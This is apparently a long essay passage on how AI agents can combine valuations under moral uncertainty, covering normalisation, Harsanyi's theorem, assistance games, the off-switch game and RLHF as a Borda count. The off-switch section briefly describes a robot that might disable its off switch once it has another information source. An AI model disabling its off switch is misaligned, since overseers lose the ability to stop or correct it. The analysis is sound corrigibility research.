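Another drawback is that both rules need more comparability between theories than expected choiceworthiness does. Suppose three theories with equal credence score option A at 0, 4 and 10, and option B at 3, 2 and 8. The medians are 4 and 3, so A wins. If we subtract 10 from both of the third theory's scores, the medians become 0 and 2, so B wins, even though the difference between the options is unchanged within each theory. A has the higher expected choiceworthiness in both cases. Szabo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all theories share a zero as well as a unit.

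They conclude that trimming a moderate amount of credence is probably the best compromise. A small trim would protect an agent against bizarre theories while leaving it sensitive to views with substantial support. But someone has to choose the cut-off, and that choice alone can determine which room the robot enters.

### The same problem with ordinary uncertainty

MacAskill and colleagues discuss the most extreme version of the problem, using a case in which Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks lying as better by 9.99 units, and 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. The expected choiceworthiness of lying is minus infinity, and would be even if his credence in absolutism were one in a trillion.

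Jacob Ross suggested either accepting this result or giving such theories zero or infinitesimal credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject both suggestions. If Doug gave absolutism zero credence, no evidence could change his mind, even if every thoughtful person he knew came to accept absolutism. Accepting the result doesn't help, because Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. The rule cannot compare any of his options when there are infinities on both sides.

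MacAskill and colleagues' main reply is that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem. Going to church has some chance of leading to an infinitely good afterlife, and decision theorists have no fully satisfactory account of why this chance should not determine everything we do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory may give implausible weight to small probabilities of astronomically good or bad outcomes. MacAskill and colleagues argue that whatever solves the problem for facts will probably solve it for morality.

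This is a good reply to anyone who treats fanaticism as a reason to ignore moral uncertainty but not ordinary risk, but it doesn't tell an agent what to do in the meantime. The usual proposal is to set upper and lower limits on value. MacAskill and colleagues say this makes decisions depend oddly on facts about the past and gives bizarre advice near the limits.

They also offer two replies that apply only to morality. Absolutism might only rank options, in which case the agent could use the Borda count, which doesn't involve infinite values. Or the two theories might agree about how bad lying is, rather than about the value of saving a life. Saving lives would then have enormous value under utilitarianism, and under absolutism it would only break ties between options with equal numbers of lies. If Doug gives even a little credence to this comparison, he should lie. MacAskill and colleagues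 say he needs 1/99 as much credence in this version of utilitarianism as in absolutism, though with their own figure of 0.01 for the badness of a lie, 1/999 would be enough. They admit that it seems more natural to assume the theories agree about the value of saving a life.

### Incomparability that spreads

A small credence can also disrupt decisions without any large numbers, because on some theories certain values can't be compared at all. MacAskill and colleagues imagine an agent with 99.99% credence in utilitarianism and 0.01% in a theory on which one person's well-being can never be compared with another's. On the second theory, one option is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The agent can save a hundred lives, prevent a different person's headache or do nothing. Under utilitarianism, these options score 1,000,000, 1 and 0.

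One natural way to include the second theory is to consider every set of numbers consistent with it, and to rank one option above another only if it has the higher expected choiceworthiness on all of them. But the theory does not compare saving the lives with preventing the headache, so the numbers could be 1 for the lives and 1 trillion for the headache. Even at 0.01% credence, the headache then outweighs the lives. With other numbers it doesn't, so the agent cannot rank the two options. Most important decisions make some people better off and others worse off, so this tiny credence would leave almost every option unranked.

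MacAskill and colleagues respond that a theory with so much internal incomparability should not be comparable with utilitarianism either. They therefore rescale the two theories to equal variance, after which saving the lives always comes out ahead. But adding a terrible option can undo this, just as adding dump changed the result in the reservoir example. If the agent could also kill ten million people, preventing the headache would again come out ahead on some of the numbers the second theory allows, so the agent could not rank the two options.

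### Large penalties in a reward function

Designers who want an agent never to do something may attach a very large penalty to it. If the agent then has to weigh its reward against an external measure, the penalty should behave like a theory with extremely high stakes. This is an inference from the results of Szabo and colleagues and the philosophers, none of whom discuss reward functions.

Suppose the reservoir's designers subtract 1 million points if the water falls below a legal minimum. There is no risk of this if the agent keeps to the schedule, a 1 in 20,000 risk if it shares the water and a 1 in 5,000 risk if it diverts all of it. The expected penalties are 0, 50 and 200 points. With equal weights and 10 points per life-year, the combined scores are:

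| Option | Without the penalty | Penalty of 1 million | Penalty of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Share | 140 | 90 | −4,860 |
| Divert | 100 | −100 | −19,900 |

An agent that cared only about reward would keep to the schedule in all three cases, so its designers would have had no reason to choose the size of the penalty carefully. If the agent also counts life-years, the size of the penalty determines whether the town gets any water. With a penalty of 100 million, the agent would keep to the schedule unless the weight on its reward fell from 50% to below about 1.2%. An error of one in a million in its risk estimate would matter as much as ten life-years.

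The rules Szabo and colleagues propose would not help much here. With equal weights, trimming can't remove either valuation. If the reward's weight were 5%, a 10% trim would remove it entirely, and the agent would ignore the legal minimum along with everything else the reward represents.

Designers could take the rule out of the reward and exclude any option with more than, say, a 1 in 10,000 risk of breaking it. The agent could then share the water but not divert it. A penalty would no longer determine how much benefit justifies a given risk of breaking the rule. But if the agent shared the water a thousand times, the chance of breaking the rule at least once would be about 5%.

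A very large penalty can be correct. If letting the water fall below the minimum could make the dam fail, with a loss of 100,000 life-years, 1 million points is the right figure at 10 points per life-year. Keeping to the schedule would then be a sensible precaution, like insuring a house. The agent can't tell from the number alone whether its designers estimated the harm or just picked a figure large enough to deter violations.

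## What coherence over many decisions requires

A water-scheduling agent would make thousands of decisions. A rule for combining valuations can look reasonable in each decision and still produce a series of choices that is worse than an available alternative on every one of those valuations. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved what an agent's choices must look like if they are consistent and respect unanimity.

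### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi was writing about people. Suppose each person ranks gambles consistently, society does too, and society never goes against a preference that everyone shares. Then society must rank gambles by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, restate the theorem for moral theories. It has three conditions:

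1. Each theory's ranking of gambles satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a choiceworthiness function CWᵢ represents it.
2. The agent's overall ranking satisfies the same axioms, so a function U represents it.
3. If every theory ranks one gamble at least as high as another, so does the agent (the Pareto condition).

It follows that there are a constant c₀ and weights c₁ to cₙ, none of them negative, such that for every option A

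U(A) = c₀ + c₁ × CW₁(A) + c₂ × CW₂(A) + … + cₙ × CWₙ(A)

Conversely, any such weights produce a ranking that meets the conditions. The weights could all be zero, for an agent that is indifferent between all options. To give every theory a positive weight, the agent must also prefer any option that is better on one theory and no worse on the others.

The reservoir example shows why the theorem is true. Every option or gamble has an expected reward and an expected number of life-years. If two gambles match on both, each valuation ranks them equally, so the Pareto condition requires the agent to rank them equally too. The agent's overall ranking can therefore depend only on those two numbers. The axioms also require the value of a gamble to be the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible results. The only functions of two numbers that preserve averages are weighted sums plus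 a constant, and the Pareto condition rules out negative weights.

An agent that combines its valuations in any other way must break one of the conditions. Suppose the reservoir agent multiplies reward by life-years, to favour options that do fairly well on both. Keep and divert each score 0. A coin toss between them yields 50 points and 5 life-years on average. If the agent multiplies these averages, the coin toss scores 250. This is higher than the score of either possible result, which violates independence. If the agent averages the two products, the coin toss scores 0, but an option that is certain to yield 50 points and 5 life-years scores 250. That option and the coin toss are equally good on both valuations, so scoring them differently violates the Pareto condition.

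Someone might reject independence because tossing a coin can be fairer than simply choosing. That person can accept the first of these results, and the theorem does not apply to them.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning agents with several reward functions. A single reward function therefore generally cannot express a rule such as "improve whichever valuation is doing worst" or "give the first valuation absolute priority".

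### The exchange rate behind an agent's choices

With two valuations, the ratio of their weights works as an exchange rate. A coherent agent therefore acts as if it had such a rate, whether or not a true rate exists. An agent that chooses to share the reservoir's water acts as if a life-year were worth between 3⅓ and 20 points. Other choices narrow this range. For example, if the agent also refuses to give up 90 points for eight life-years, its rate must be below 11.25 points per life-year.

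Almost any single choice fits some rate. Hänni and Popper stress that the theorem becomes demanding only over several choices, which must "hang together" by maximising the same weighted sum.

An agent's choices do not show how much of a weight comes from credence and how much from the exchange rate. An agent that acts as if a life-year were worth 10 points might have equal credence in the two theories and a true rate of 10, or credence 1/11 in the theory about health and a rate of 100. An observer who saw only its choices could not tell whether it doubted that health matters or thought that health matters less.

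Stefan Riedener has used a version of the theorem to support comparisons between theories, starting from an agent's judgements about what is best overall. Gustafsson objects that many sets of overall judgements satisfy the axioms and the Pareto condition, and that choosing between them seems arbitrary. This is a fair objection to using the theorem alone to set exchange rates, because an agent that always valued a life-year at a thousandth of a point would pass the test but never send the town any water.

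An agent might also lack a precise rate. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) extends Harsanyi's approach to rankings represented by a set of utility functions. It criticises earlier rules for letting the overall ranking leave out a utility function that everyone's set contains, and proposes a stronger Pareto condition to prevent this. An agent without a precise rate could treat every rate from 10 to 60 points per life-year as acceptable. It would still need to remember its earlier choices, because using 10 on one occasion and 60 on another can leave it worse off.

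### What a shifting rate costs

Rescaling the valuations for each decision can change the rate from one day to the next. In the reservoir example, adding the dump option raised the value of a life-year from 10 points to about 91 under range normalisation, and from about 10.5 to 93 under variance normalisation.

Suppose the agent uses range normalisation each morning on the options for that day's main schedule, and applies the resulting rate to smaller requests during the day. On Monday, the valve for dumping water is jammed. By Tuesday, an engineer has repaired it. The agent accepts one request each day:

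| Day | Points per life-year | Change in reward | Change in life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | +30 | −2 |
| Tuesday | 91 | −50 | +1 |
| Both days | | −20 | −1 |

Each request is worth accepting at that day's rate, but accepting both leaves the agent 20 points and one life-year worse off than refusing both. An agent with a fixed rate would never accept both, because Monday's request is worth accepting only if a life-year is worth less than 15 points, and Tuesday's only if it is worth more than 50.

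It would not help the agent to foresee on Monday that it will accept Tuesday's request whatever it does on Monday. It would lose 20 points and one life-year overall by accepting Monday's request, or lose 50 points and gain one life-year by refusing it. At Monday's rate, these are net losses of 30 and 40 points, so it would still accept Monday's request. To avoid the loss, it would have to commit in advance to refusing Tuesday's.

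Bargaining can waste value in the same way if it is applied to each decision separately. In an example from Hänni and Popper, two theories favour different options in each of two decisions, and each theory assigns 0 to the option it doesn't favour. In the first decision, both theories assign 1 to their favoured option. In the second, theory one assigns 2 to its favoured option and theory two assigns 1. With equal credences and a disagreement point of 0 for both theories, the Nash solution is a fair coin toss for each decision. The first toss maximises a weighted sum only if the theories have equal weights, and the second only if theory two has twice the weight of theory one.

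The inconsistency makes theory one worse off without helping theory two. The two coin tosses give an average of 1.5 to theory one and 1 to theory two. If theory two decided the first question and theory one the second, theory one would get 2 and theory two would still get 1.

### Gustafsson's argument

Gustafsson shows that a similar loss can occur when the agent's credences change. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories, T₁ and T₂, and is about to read a new paper that will support one of them. Its credence in that theory will rise to 0.6. It will then choose between going up and going down, with values that depend on which theory the paper supports:

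| Paper supports | Up, according to T₁ | Up, according to T₂ | Down, according to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| T₂ | 1 | 5 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory selects up whichever theory the paper supports, because that theory becomes the favourite and ranks up first. If T₁ is true, the paper has a 60% chance of supporting it and a 40% chance of supporting T₂. According to T₁, always going up is therefore worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average, while always going down is worth 4. The figures for T₂ are the same. The agent can therefore see before reading the paper that its plan has a lower expected value than always going down on both theories.

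The Borda rule, range normalisation and variance normalisation also select up in both cases, because with only two options, all three select the one ranked higher by the theory with more credence.

The plan still fails if the agent considers the two results equally likely and so uses 50% instead of 60% and 40%, because the plan would then be worth only 3 on each theory. Gustafsson adds that a general principle based on the 50% figure would sometimes rule out maximising expected choiceworthiness too, even when the theories have a genuine common unit.

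Gustafsson also has a version in which the stakes don't depend on what the agent learns from the paper, a dependence that may seem contrived. Whatever the agent learns, it is equally likely to face either of two decisions. In one, going up is worth 7 on T₁ and 1 on T₂. In the other, these values are reversed. Going down is worth 6 on both theories in either decision. Under My Favourite Theory, the agent goes up only when that is better on its current favourite theory. This plan is worth 5.3 on each theory, while always going down is worth 6.

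Gustafsson thinks the problem affects any rule that avoids comparing theories. Without such comparisons, each choice in the first example is just a disagreement between two theories, one of which is slightly more credible. The agent seems to have no option but to follow the more credible one. But doing so every time leads to the plan that both theories reject.

Hänni and Popper count My Favourite Theory as rational because it maximises a weighted sum in which one theory has all the weight. This is true only while the agent's favourite stays the same. When the favourite changes, all the weight moves to the new favourite.

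### Fixing the rate or rejecting the demand

A fixed exchange rate prevents the loss. Suppose one unit on T₂ is worth k units on T₁. In the first example, an agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness goes up after support for T₁ only if k is below 0.5, and after support for T₂ only if k is above 2. No value of k meets both conditions, so the agent never goes up in both cases. Gustafsson concludes that maximising expected choiceworthiness might be the best approach even if the rate is partly arbitrary. He also mentions that rationality might require being certain of one moral theory, but admits that this would not help anyone who is uncertain.

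The agent could instead choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it. If it rescales the theories over all four available plans, always going down scores best under range normalisation. But its choice after reading the paper then depends on options it would have had only if the paper's contents had been different, which Gustafsson finds implausible. He also sees no reason why one moment should have special authority over later ones. He similarly finds it odd that, under broad rescaling with a fundamental prior, the right choice now depends on beliefs the agent held before it had any evidence.

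The other reply is to deny that choices must be coherent over time. MacAskill and colleagues consider the worry that their rescaling rules could make an agent a "money pump", meaning that someone could lead it through a series of trades to an option strictly worse than the one it started with. They doubt such arguments, citing Arif Ahmed's claim that agents with cyclical preferences can avoid exploitation. Gustafsson answers that even a minimal amount of reasoning backwards from the last choice defeats Ahmed's response.

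A defender of separate decisions can still say that each choice was reasonable when the agent made it. Once the agent has read the paper, the two theories disagree about what it should do, so it is not overruling a unanimous verdict. But the agent's plan fails by each theory's own standards, so the objection to it does not assume an exchange rate between the theories. Those who want to avoid comparing theories therefore cannot dismiss the objection as a disguised comparison.

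The objection seems especially strong for AI systems, although Gustafsson does not discuss them. Designers who choose a decision rule before deploying a system are choosing a plan, and they would have little reason to choose one that is worse than another on every theory they take seriously. The plan can still specify how the system should respond to later evidence.

### When the weights should change

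An agent with a fixed exchange rate can still change its mind about morality. Following Nick Beckstead, Hänni and Popper treat moral intuitions as readings from an imperfect instrument. Moral theories differ in how likely a given intuition would be if they were true, and in how often intuitions would be mistaken. When the agent has an intuition about a moral question, it should multiply each theory's weight by the probability of that intuition if the theory were true.

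Suppose the reservoir agent starts with equal credence in a theory about promises and a theory about health, and a life-year is worth 10 points. It then has an intuition that had a probability of 0.9 under the health theory and 0.3 under the promise theory. The health theory now has three times the weight of the promise theory, so a life-year counts for 30 points and the agent should divert the water instead of sharing it. Unlike repairing a valve, this shift in credence is a reason to change the decision, even though the exchange rate between the theories has not changed.

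Weights can also change for a less obvious reason. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) points out that Harsanyi's setting doesn't allow for people with different prior beliefs or for sequential decisions. Suppose the agent serves both the customers and the town. The customers think the chance of rain tomorrow is 90%, and the residents think it is 10%. Rain doesn't affect the value of any option. One plan is to keep to the schedule if it rains and divert the water if it doesn't. The customers expect this plan to earn 90 points, and the residents expect it to protect nine life-years, so both groups prefer it to sharing, which yields 80 points and six life-years.

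An agent with fixed weights and a single forecast would have no reason to make its choice depend on whether it rains. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) proves that when the people an agent serves have different beliefs, its policy must give more weight over time to those whose predictions were more accurate, or some alternative would be better for all of them. If they share the same beliefs, Harsanyi's fixed weights are enough. The two forecasts cannot both be accurate, though, so the agreement about rain rests on a mistake and is a weaker reason for action than agreement based on shared beliefs.

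*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) explains another difficulty, which arises when valuations treat time differently. A Markovian reward depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened before. Suppose a point of reward loses 10% of its value for each day it is delayed, while a life-year keeps its full value. If the agent values a life-year today at 10 points, it values a life-year ten days from now at about 29 of the points it could earn that day, so it plans to divert the water then. If it restarts the count when the tenth day arrives, a life-year is again worth 10 points, and it shares the water instead. To follow its original plan, it has to keep track of how much time has passed.

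### Updating consistency

When new evidence justifies giving a moral theory more credence, an agent should not switch from its chosen option to one that the theory ranks lower. MacAskill and colleagues call this condition updating consistency, and it is one of their reasons for preferring the Borda rule to methods based on head-to-head votes. In one of their examples, a military commander becomes more confident in a theory that ranks heavily arming her soldiers above bombing an ammunition factory, and a head-to-head method then changes its recommendation from arming the soldiers to bombing the factory.

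Combining different kinds of theory raises the problem again. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, considers three general approaches. An agent can add structure to theories that only rank options, remove structure from theories that provide more, or combine the theories in stages. He finds notable drawbacks in all three. MacAskill and colleagues, to whom Owen Cotton-Barratt first suggested the possibility of such a problem, show how a procedure in stages can fail:

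| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₁, which only ranks options | 4/9 | first | second | third |
| T₂ | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| T₃ | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

T₂ and T₃ share a unit, so the agent combines them first. It has more credence in T₃ than in T₂, so their joint ranking is C, B, A, with a weight of 5/9. The Borda rule then selects C by five votes to four. If the agent's credence in T₂ falls to zero, T₁ has 4/7 of the credence and T₃ has 3/7, so A wins, even though the theory the agent gave up ranks A first. This happens because the joint ranking had the combined weight of T₂ and T₃, although the two theories largely cancel out.

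MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to solve this by rescaling all the theories together in one step, as they do when combining Borda scores with interval-scale theories. This selects A both before and after the change. But Christian Tarsney pointed out to them that the problem can return when the agent is also unsure about the facts. In his example, the agent has credence 4/9 in T₁, which scores the options 20, 10 and 0. T₂ gives the same scores in one state of the world and 0, 10 and 20 in another. The agent has credence 2/9 in T₂ together with the first state and 3/9 in T₂ together with the second.

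T₂'s expected scores are 8, 10 and 12. If the agent rescales these to the same variance as T₁'s scores, C wins. If it then rules out the first state, T₂'s scores become 0, 10 and 20, and A wins, even though the state it ruled out favoured A. The exchange rate has shifted again, from five units on T₁ for each unit on T₂ while the agent was unsure about the facts to one for one afterwards.

MacAskill and colleagues tentatively respond that an agent should rescale the value of outcomes and then take the expectation over facts and moral theories together. This avoids stretching T₂'s scores merely because the agent is unsure about the facts. It also overrides any moral theory that has its own rule about risk, such as choosing the option with the best worst case. MacAskill and colleagues accept this drawback because they regard attitudes to uncertainty as a matter of rationality, not morality.

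### Credences that depend on the action

Most work on moral uncertainty assumes that an agent uses the same credences for every option. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, drop this assumption because an AI system may apply a theory reliably to one action but not another. They imagine a firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country. It can save either scarce insulin in one room or an unconscious patient in another. The value of the insulin depends on how long the blockade lasts, and the robot has too little computing power to predict this well.

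The robot starts with credence 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where they exist and calculates consequences elsewhere. For each room, Szabo and Modgil multiply each theory's credence by a reliability score for its evaluation, then rescale the results to sum to 1. The score is 0.1 for evaluations that require calculation, and 1 for the two-level theory's evaluation of the right room, because that theory has a simple rule about saving lives.

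| | Left room: credence | Left room: score | Right room: credence | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot goes right, although both theories rank the left room higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires an agent to prefer an option that every theory ranks strictly higher. Szabo and Modgil prove that such violations are possible for a whole class of decision rules and ways of adjusting credences. They call the result a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within separate groups reverses when the groups are combined, and do not consider it a defect. They illustrate the paradox with 1973 admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. Men had the higher admission rate overall, but women had the higher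 rate in four of the six largest departments. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

The arithmetic is similar, but the Berkeley case seems to support the opposite conclusion. The departmental figures there showed that the overall rate was a misleading guide to how departments treated women. By the same reasoning, the robot should trust the comparison within each theory, and the left room is better under both.

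The result also depends on where each theory's zero is set. If we add 3 to both of act utilitarianism's scores, they become 4 and 3, the same as the other theory's. The left room then has an expected choiceworthiness of 4 and the right room 3, so the robot goes left instead of right. Adding a constant would make no difference if every option had the same credences.

Szabo and Modgil are right that a robot should take account of unreliable predictions. But a poor forecast about the blockade is a reason to doubt the score for saving the insulin, not to believe that different moral theories are true of the two rooms. Suppose the robot allowed for errors in its forecast by lowering the two-level theory's score for the left room from 4 to 2. That theory would then favour the right room, so the theories would disagree. With the original credences, the left room would score at most 1.4 and the right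 room 1.2, so the robot would still go left unless it also lowered act utilitarianism's score for the insulin below about 0.67.

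## Agents that treat their valuation as an estimate of what people value

If an agent had no goals apart from people's goals, designers would not have to weigh the two against each other. Such an agent would try to bring about whatever people value, start out unsure what that is, and learn from what they do. Its internal valuation would serve only as an estimate, which is one of the three possible roles. The agent would still have to compare its hypotheses about what people value, and it would usually serve more than one person.

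### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a formal model of this design, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible value of θ, and revises it as it watches her. The robot does not copy her desires, so if she makes coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee rather than to want coffee itself.

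In one example, the two of them make office supplies, and θ is the weight she puts on paperclips as opposed to staples. To her, p paperclips and q staples are worth

θ × p + (1 − θ) × q

The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. At the start, it considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Suppose it expects her to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, and she does so. The remaining values of θ average 1/6, so 90 staples are worth 75 on average. Since 50 of each are worth only 50, the robot makes 90 staples.

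Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the robot has nothing more to learn, its best policy maximises the average of the reward functions it considers possible. For an option A, this average is

P(θ₁) × R(A; θ₁) + P(θ₂) × R(A; θ₂) + …

where R(A; θ₁) is the reward for A if θ₁ is the true parameter. The formula is the same as the one for expected choiceworthiness, with candidate reward functions in place of moral theories. It therefore also needs the candidates to share a unit.

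A human who knows that the robot is learning has a reason to teach it. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one item of each kind is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, whereas if she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She should therefore make one of each, accepting a loss of 0.02 to show the robot that she cares about both. In simulations of a robot learning to navigate a grid, demonstrations designed to teach led to better results than those that maximised the demonstrator's own reward.

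Larger games are hard to solve. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that a few earlier studies used small grid worlds with about ten or fewer reward parameters. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game. In the long run, these algorithms achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best joint policy. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) finds exact solutions for a class of problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

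### A unit hidden in the prior

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the human's behaviour cannot reveal the scale of her reward function, because rescaling the function does not change which behaviour is best. But if the robot averages over several reward functions, the scale of each one determines how much it affects the average.

The office example shows how this can happen unnoticed. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to θ being 0.1 or 0.9 and must act without seeing the human do anything. The table gives three ways to write the same two hypotheses.

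| How the designers write the rewards | Paperclip and staple if θ is 0.1 | Paperclip and staple if θ is 0.9 | The robot makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two weights add up to 1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 50 of each |
| A paperclip is always worth 1 | 1 and 9 | 1 and 1/9 | 90 staples |
| A staple is always worth 1 | 1/9 and 1 | 9 and 1 | 90 paperclips |

Under each hypothesis, a human acting for herself would make the same choices whichever row the designers used. By watching her, the robot could learn whether θ is 0.1 or 0.9, and then the rows would no longer conflict. But while it is unsure about θ, it cannot learn which row to use by watching her. Designers who make the weights add up to 1 have normalised the two hypotheses, perhaps without noticing. This treats paperclips and staples alike, which seems reasonable here, but it is an assumption about stakes rather than something the robot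 learned.

Some researchers make this kind of choice openly. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a condition, such as a fixed reward for a reference action, to select one reward function from all those that fit the observed behaviour. Such a condition is convenient for describing behaviour, but a robot that is unsure what someone wants can act differently depending on which item serves as the reference, as the last two rows of the table show.

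People's mistakes might seem to provide a scale. A common model assumes that the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × [u(x) − u(y)]))

where u is the person's utility function and β measures how reliably she chooses what she prefers. If she picks x 99% of the time, β multiplied by the difference in utility must be about 4.6. The difference could be 4.6 with a β of 1, or 1 with a β of 4.6. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) remarks that its model of this type has no reference level for a person's uncertainty across different situations, so choosing β is not straightforward. If designers simply assume the same β throughout, a person who is tired and makes more mistakes will appear to care less.

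The problem is still easier than comparing moral theories, because all the hypotheses are about one actual person. If they all give the same value for how much an hour of her time matters to her, hours can be the unit. But hypotheses that differ on whether she thinks contracts are sacred might also differ on how much an hour matters to her.

### The off-switch game

An agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it, and in the simplest case it doesn't need a common unit to see this. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot considering an action whose value to a person is U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a rational person will allow the action if U is positive and switch the robot off if U is negative.

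Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is then never worse than the robot's other choices. It is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be positive and could be negative. The advantage of waiting over the next best choice is the smaller of two quantities:

P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] and P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

Here E[U | U > 0] is the average value of the action if it is good, and E[−U | U < 0] is the average harm if it is bad.

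Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 2 on average, stopping yields 0, and waiting yields 6 because the person allows the action only if it is good. Now suppose the designers wrote the hypothesis that the action is bad in units a third as large, so that its −10 becomes −30. Acting then yields −6 on average, but waiting still yields 6, because the person only needs to know whether the action is good or bad for her, and changing the unit doesn't change the sign.

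This independence from units disappears if asking reduces the value of the outcome or the person makes mistakes. The table shows the expected results if asking reduces that value by 5, for example because a delay wastes water, and the person makes the wrong decision 35% of the time.

| Choice | Possible harm of 10 | Possible harm of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 2 | −6 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, at no cost | 6 | 6 |
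| Ask, at a cost of 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask someone who is wrong 35% of the time, at no cost | 2.5 | −0.3 |

If asking costs 5, the robot should act on the first scale and ask on the second. If asking costs nothing but the person is unreliable, it should ask on the first scale and switch itself off on the second. The cost also needs a unit. If asking costs 5 in each hypothesis's own units, tripling the second hypothesis raises the cost of asking under it to 15. Asking is then worth −3 on average, so the robot should switch itself off.

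The unit can matter even if asking has no downside and the person is always right. Suppose the robot could also take an action worth −10 on the first hypothesis and +10 on the second, but can propose only one of the two actions. Proposing the original action yields 6 on average, and proposing the other yields 4. If the second hypothesis's numbers are tripled, proposing the other action yields 12, so the robot should propose it instead.

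Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error, with mistakes rarer when more is at stake, but they do not include a penalty for asking. The robot's incentive to wait grows as it becomes less certain about the action's value, and shrinks as the human becomes less reliable. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school. The right action is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any distribution of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

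A robot that is sure an action is good expects to gain nothing by waiting for the human's decision, even if it is wrong. Designers cannot avoid this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then have no idea which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that in their model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If there were another source, the robot might disable its off switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself.

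For an agent facing moral uncertainty, the more basic limitation is that the person has to know whether an action's value is positive or negative. A resident knows whether she wants the fountain switched on, but she may be as unsure as the agent about whether a broken contract is worse than a town's ill health. Her better claim to make the decision may be a good enough reason to ask her, but she still has to compare the two.

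### Preference training as a vote

Developers of chatbots already estimate what people value, and they use many people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that gives each answer a number. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high numbers. The usual reward model assumes that the probability of an annotator preferring answer a to answer b is

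e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

which is known as the Bradley–Terry model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, this treats every comparison as if it came from the same probability model, whoever made it. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a review of how developers collect and combine these judgements finds that they do so in strikingly different ways and often give little or no justification.

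Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what such a model learns when annotators differ. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the annotators' judgements but is missing from the data, such as an annotator's income or instructions. They prove that the fitted numbers rank answers by Borda count, which here is the average probability that an annotator prefers an answer to another one. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model flexible enough to give each answer any number.

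In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from poor families. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grants and 20% gain 10. Including the information raises average utility by 1.2 units, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

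Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count of an answer is its average percentile across annotators. The model in effect replaces each annotator's utility for an answer with the share of answers she likes less. It therefore rescales everyone's utilities before adding them, like the methods that give moral theories an equal say, although nobody chose this rescaling for its fairness. The rescaling reduces the influence of extreme preferences, which is bad for the poorer students but protects everyone else from a small group with extreme demands.

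The choice of answers to compare can then change the result. Suppose annotators compare three plans for the reservoir, called keep, share and divert, and 55% of the annotators care only about punctual deliveries and 45% only about life-years. Keep wins 55% of its comparisons, share 50% and divert 45%. Now add the plan to release a trickle of water, worth 45 points and 4.5 life-years, which everyone thinks is worse than sharing. Share now wins 67% of its comparisons and keep still wins 55%, so the reward model ranks share first.

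Preference training ranks answers by their average utility in some cases, such as when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They add that annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as voters do under the Borda rule.

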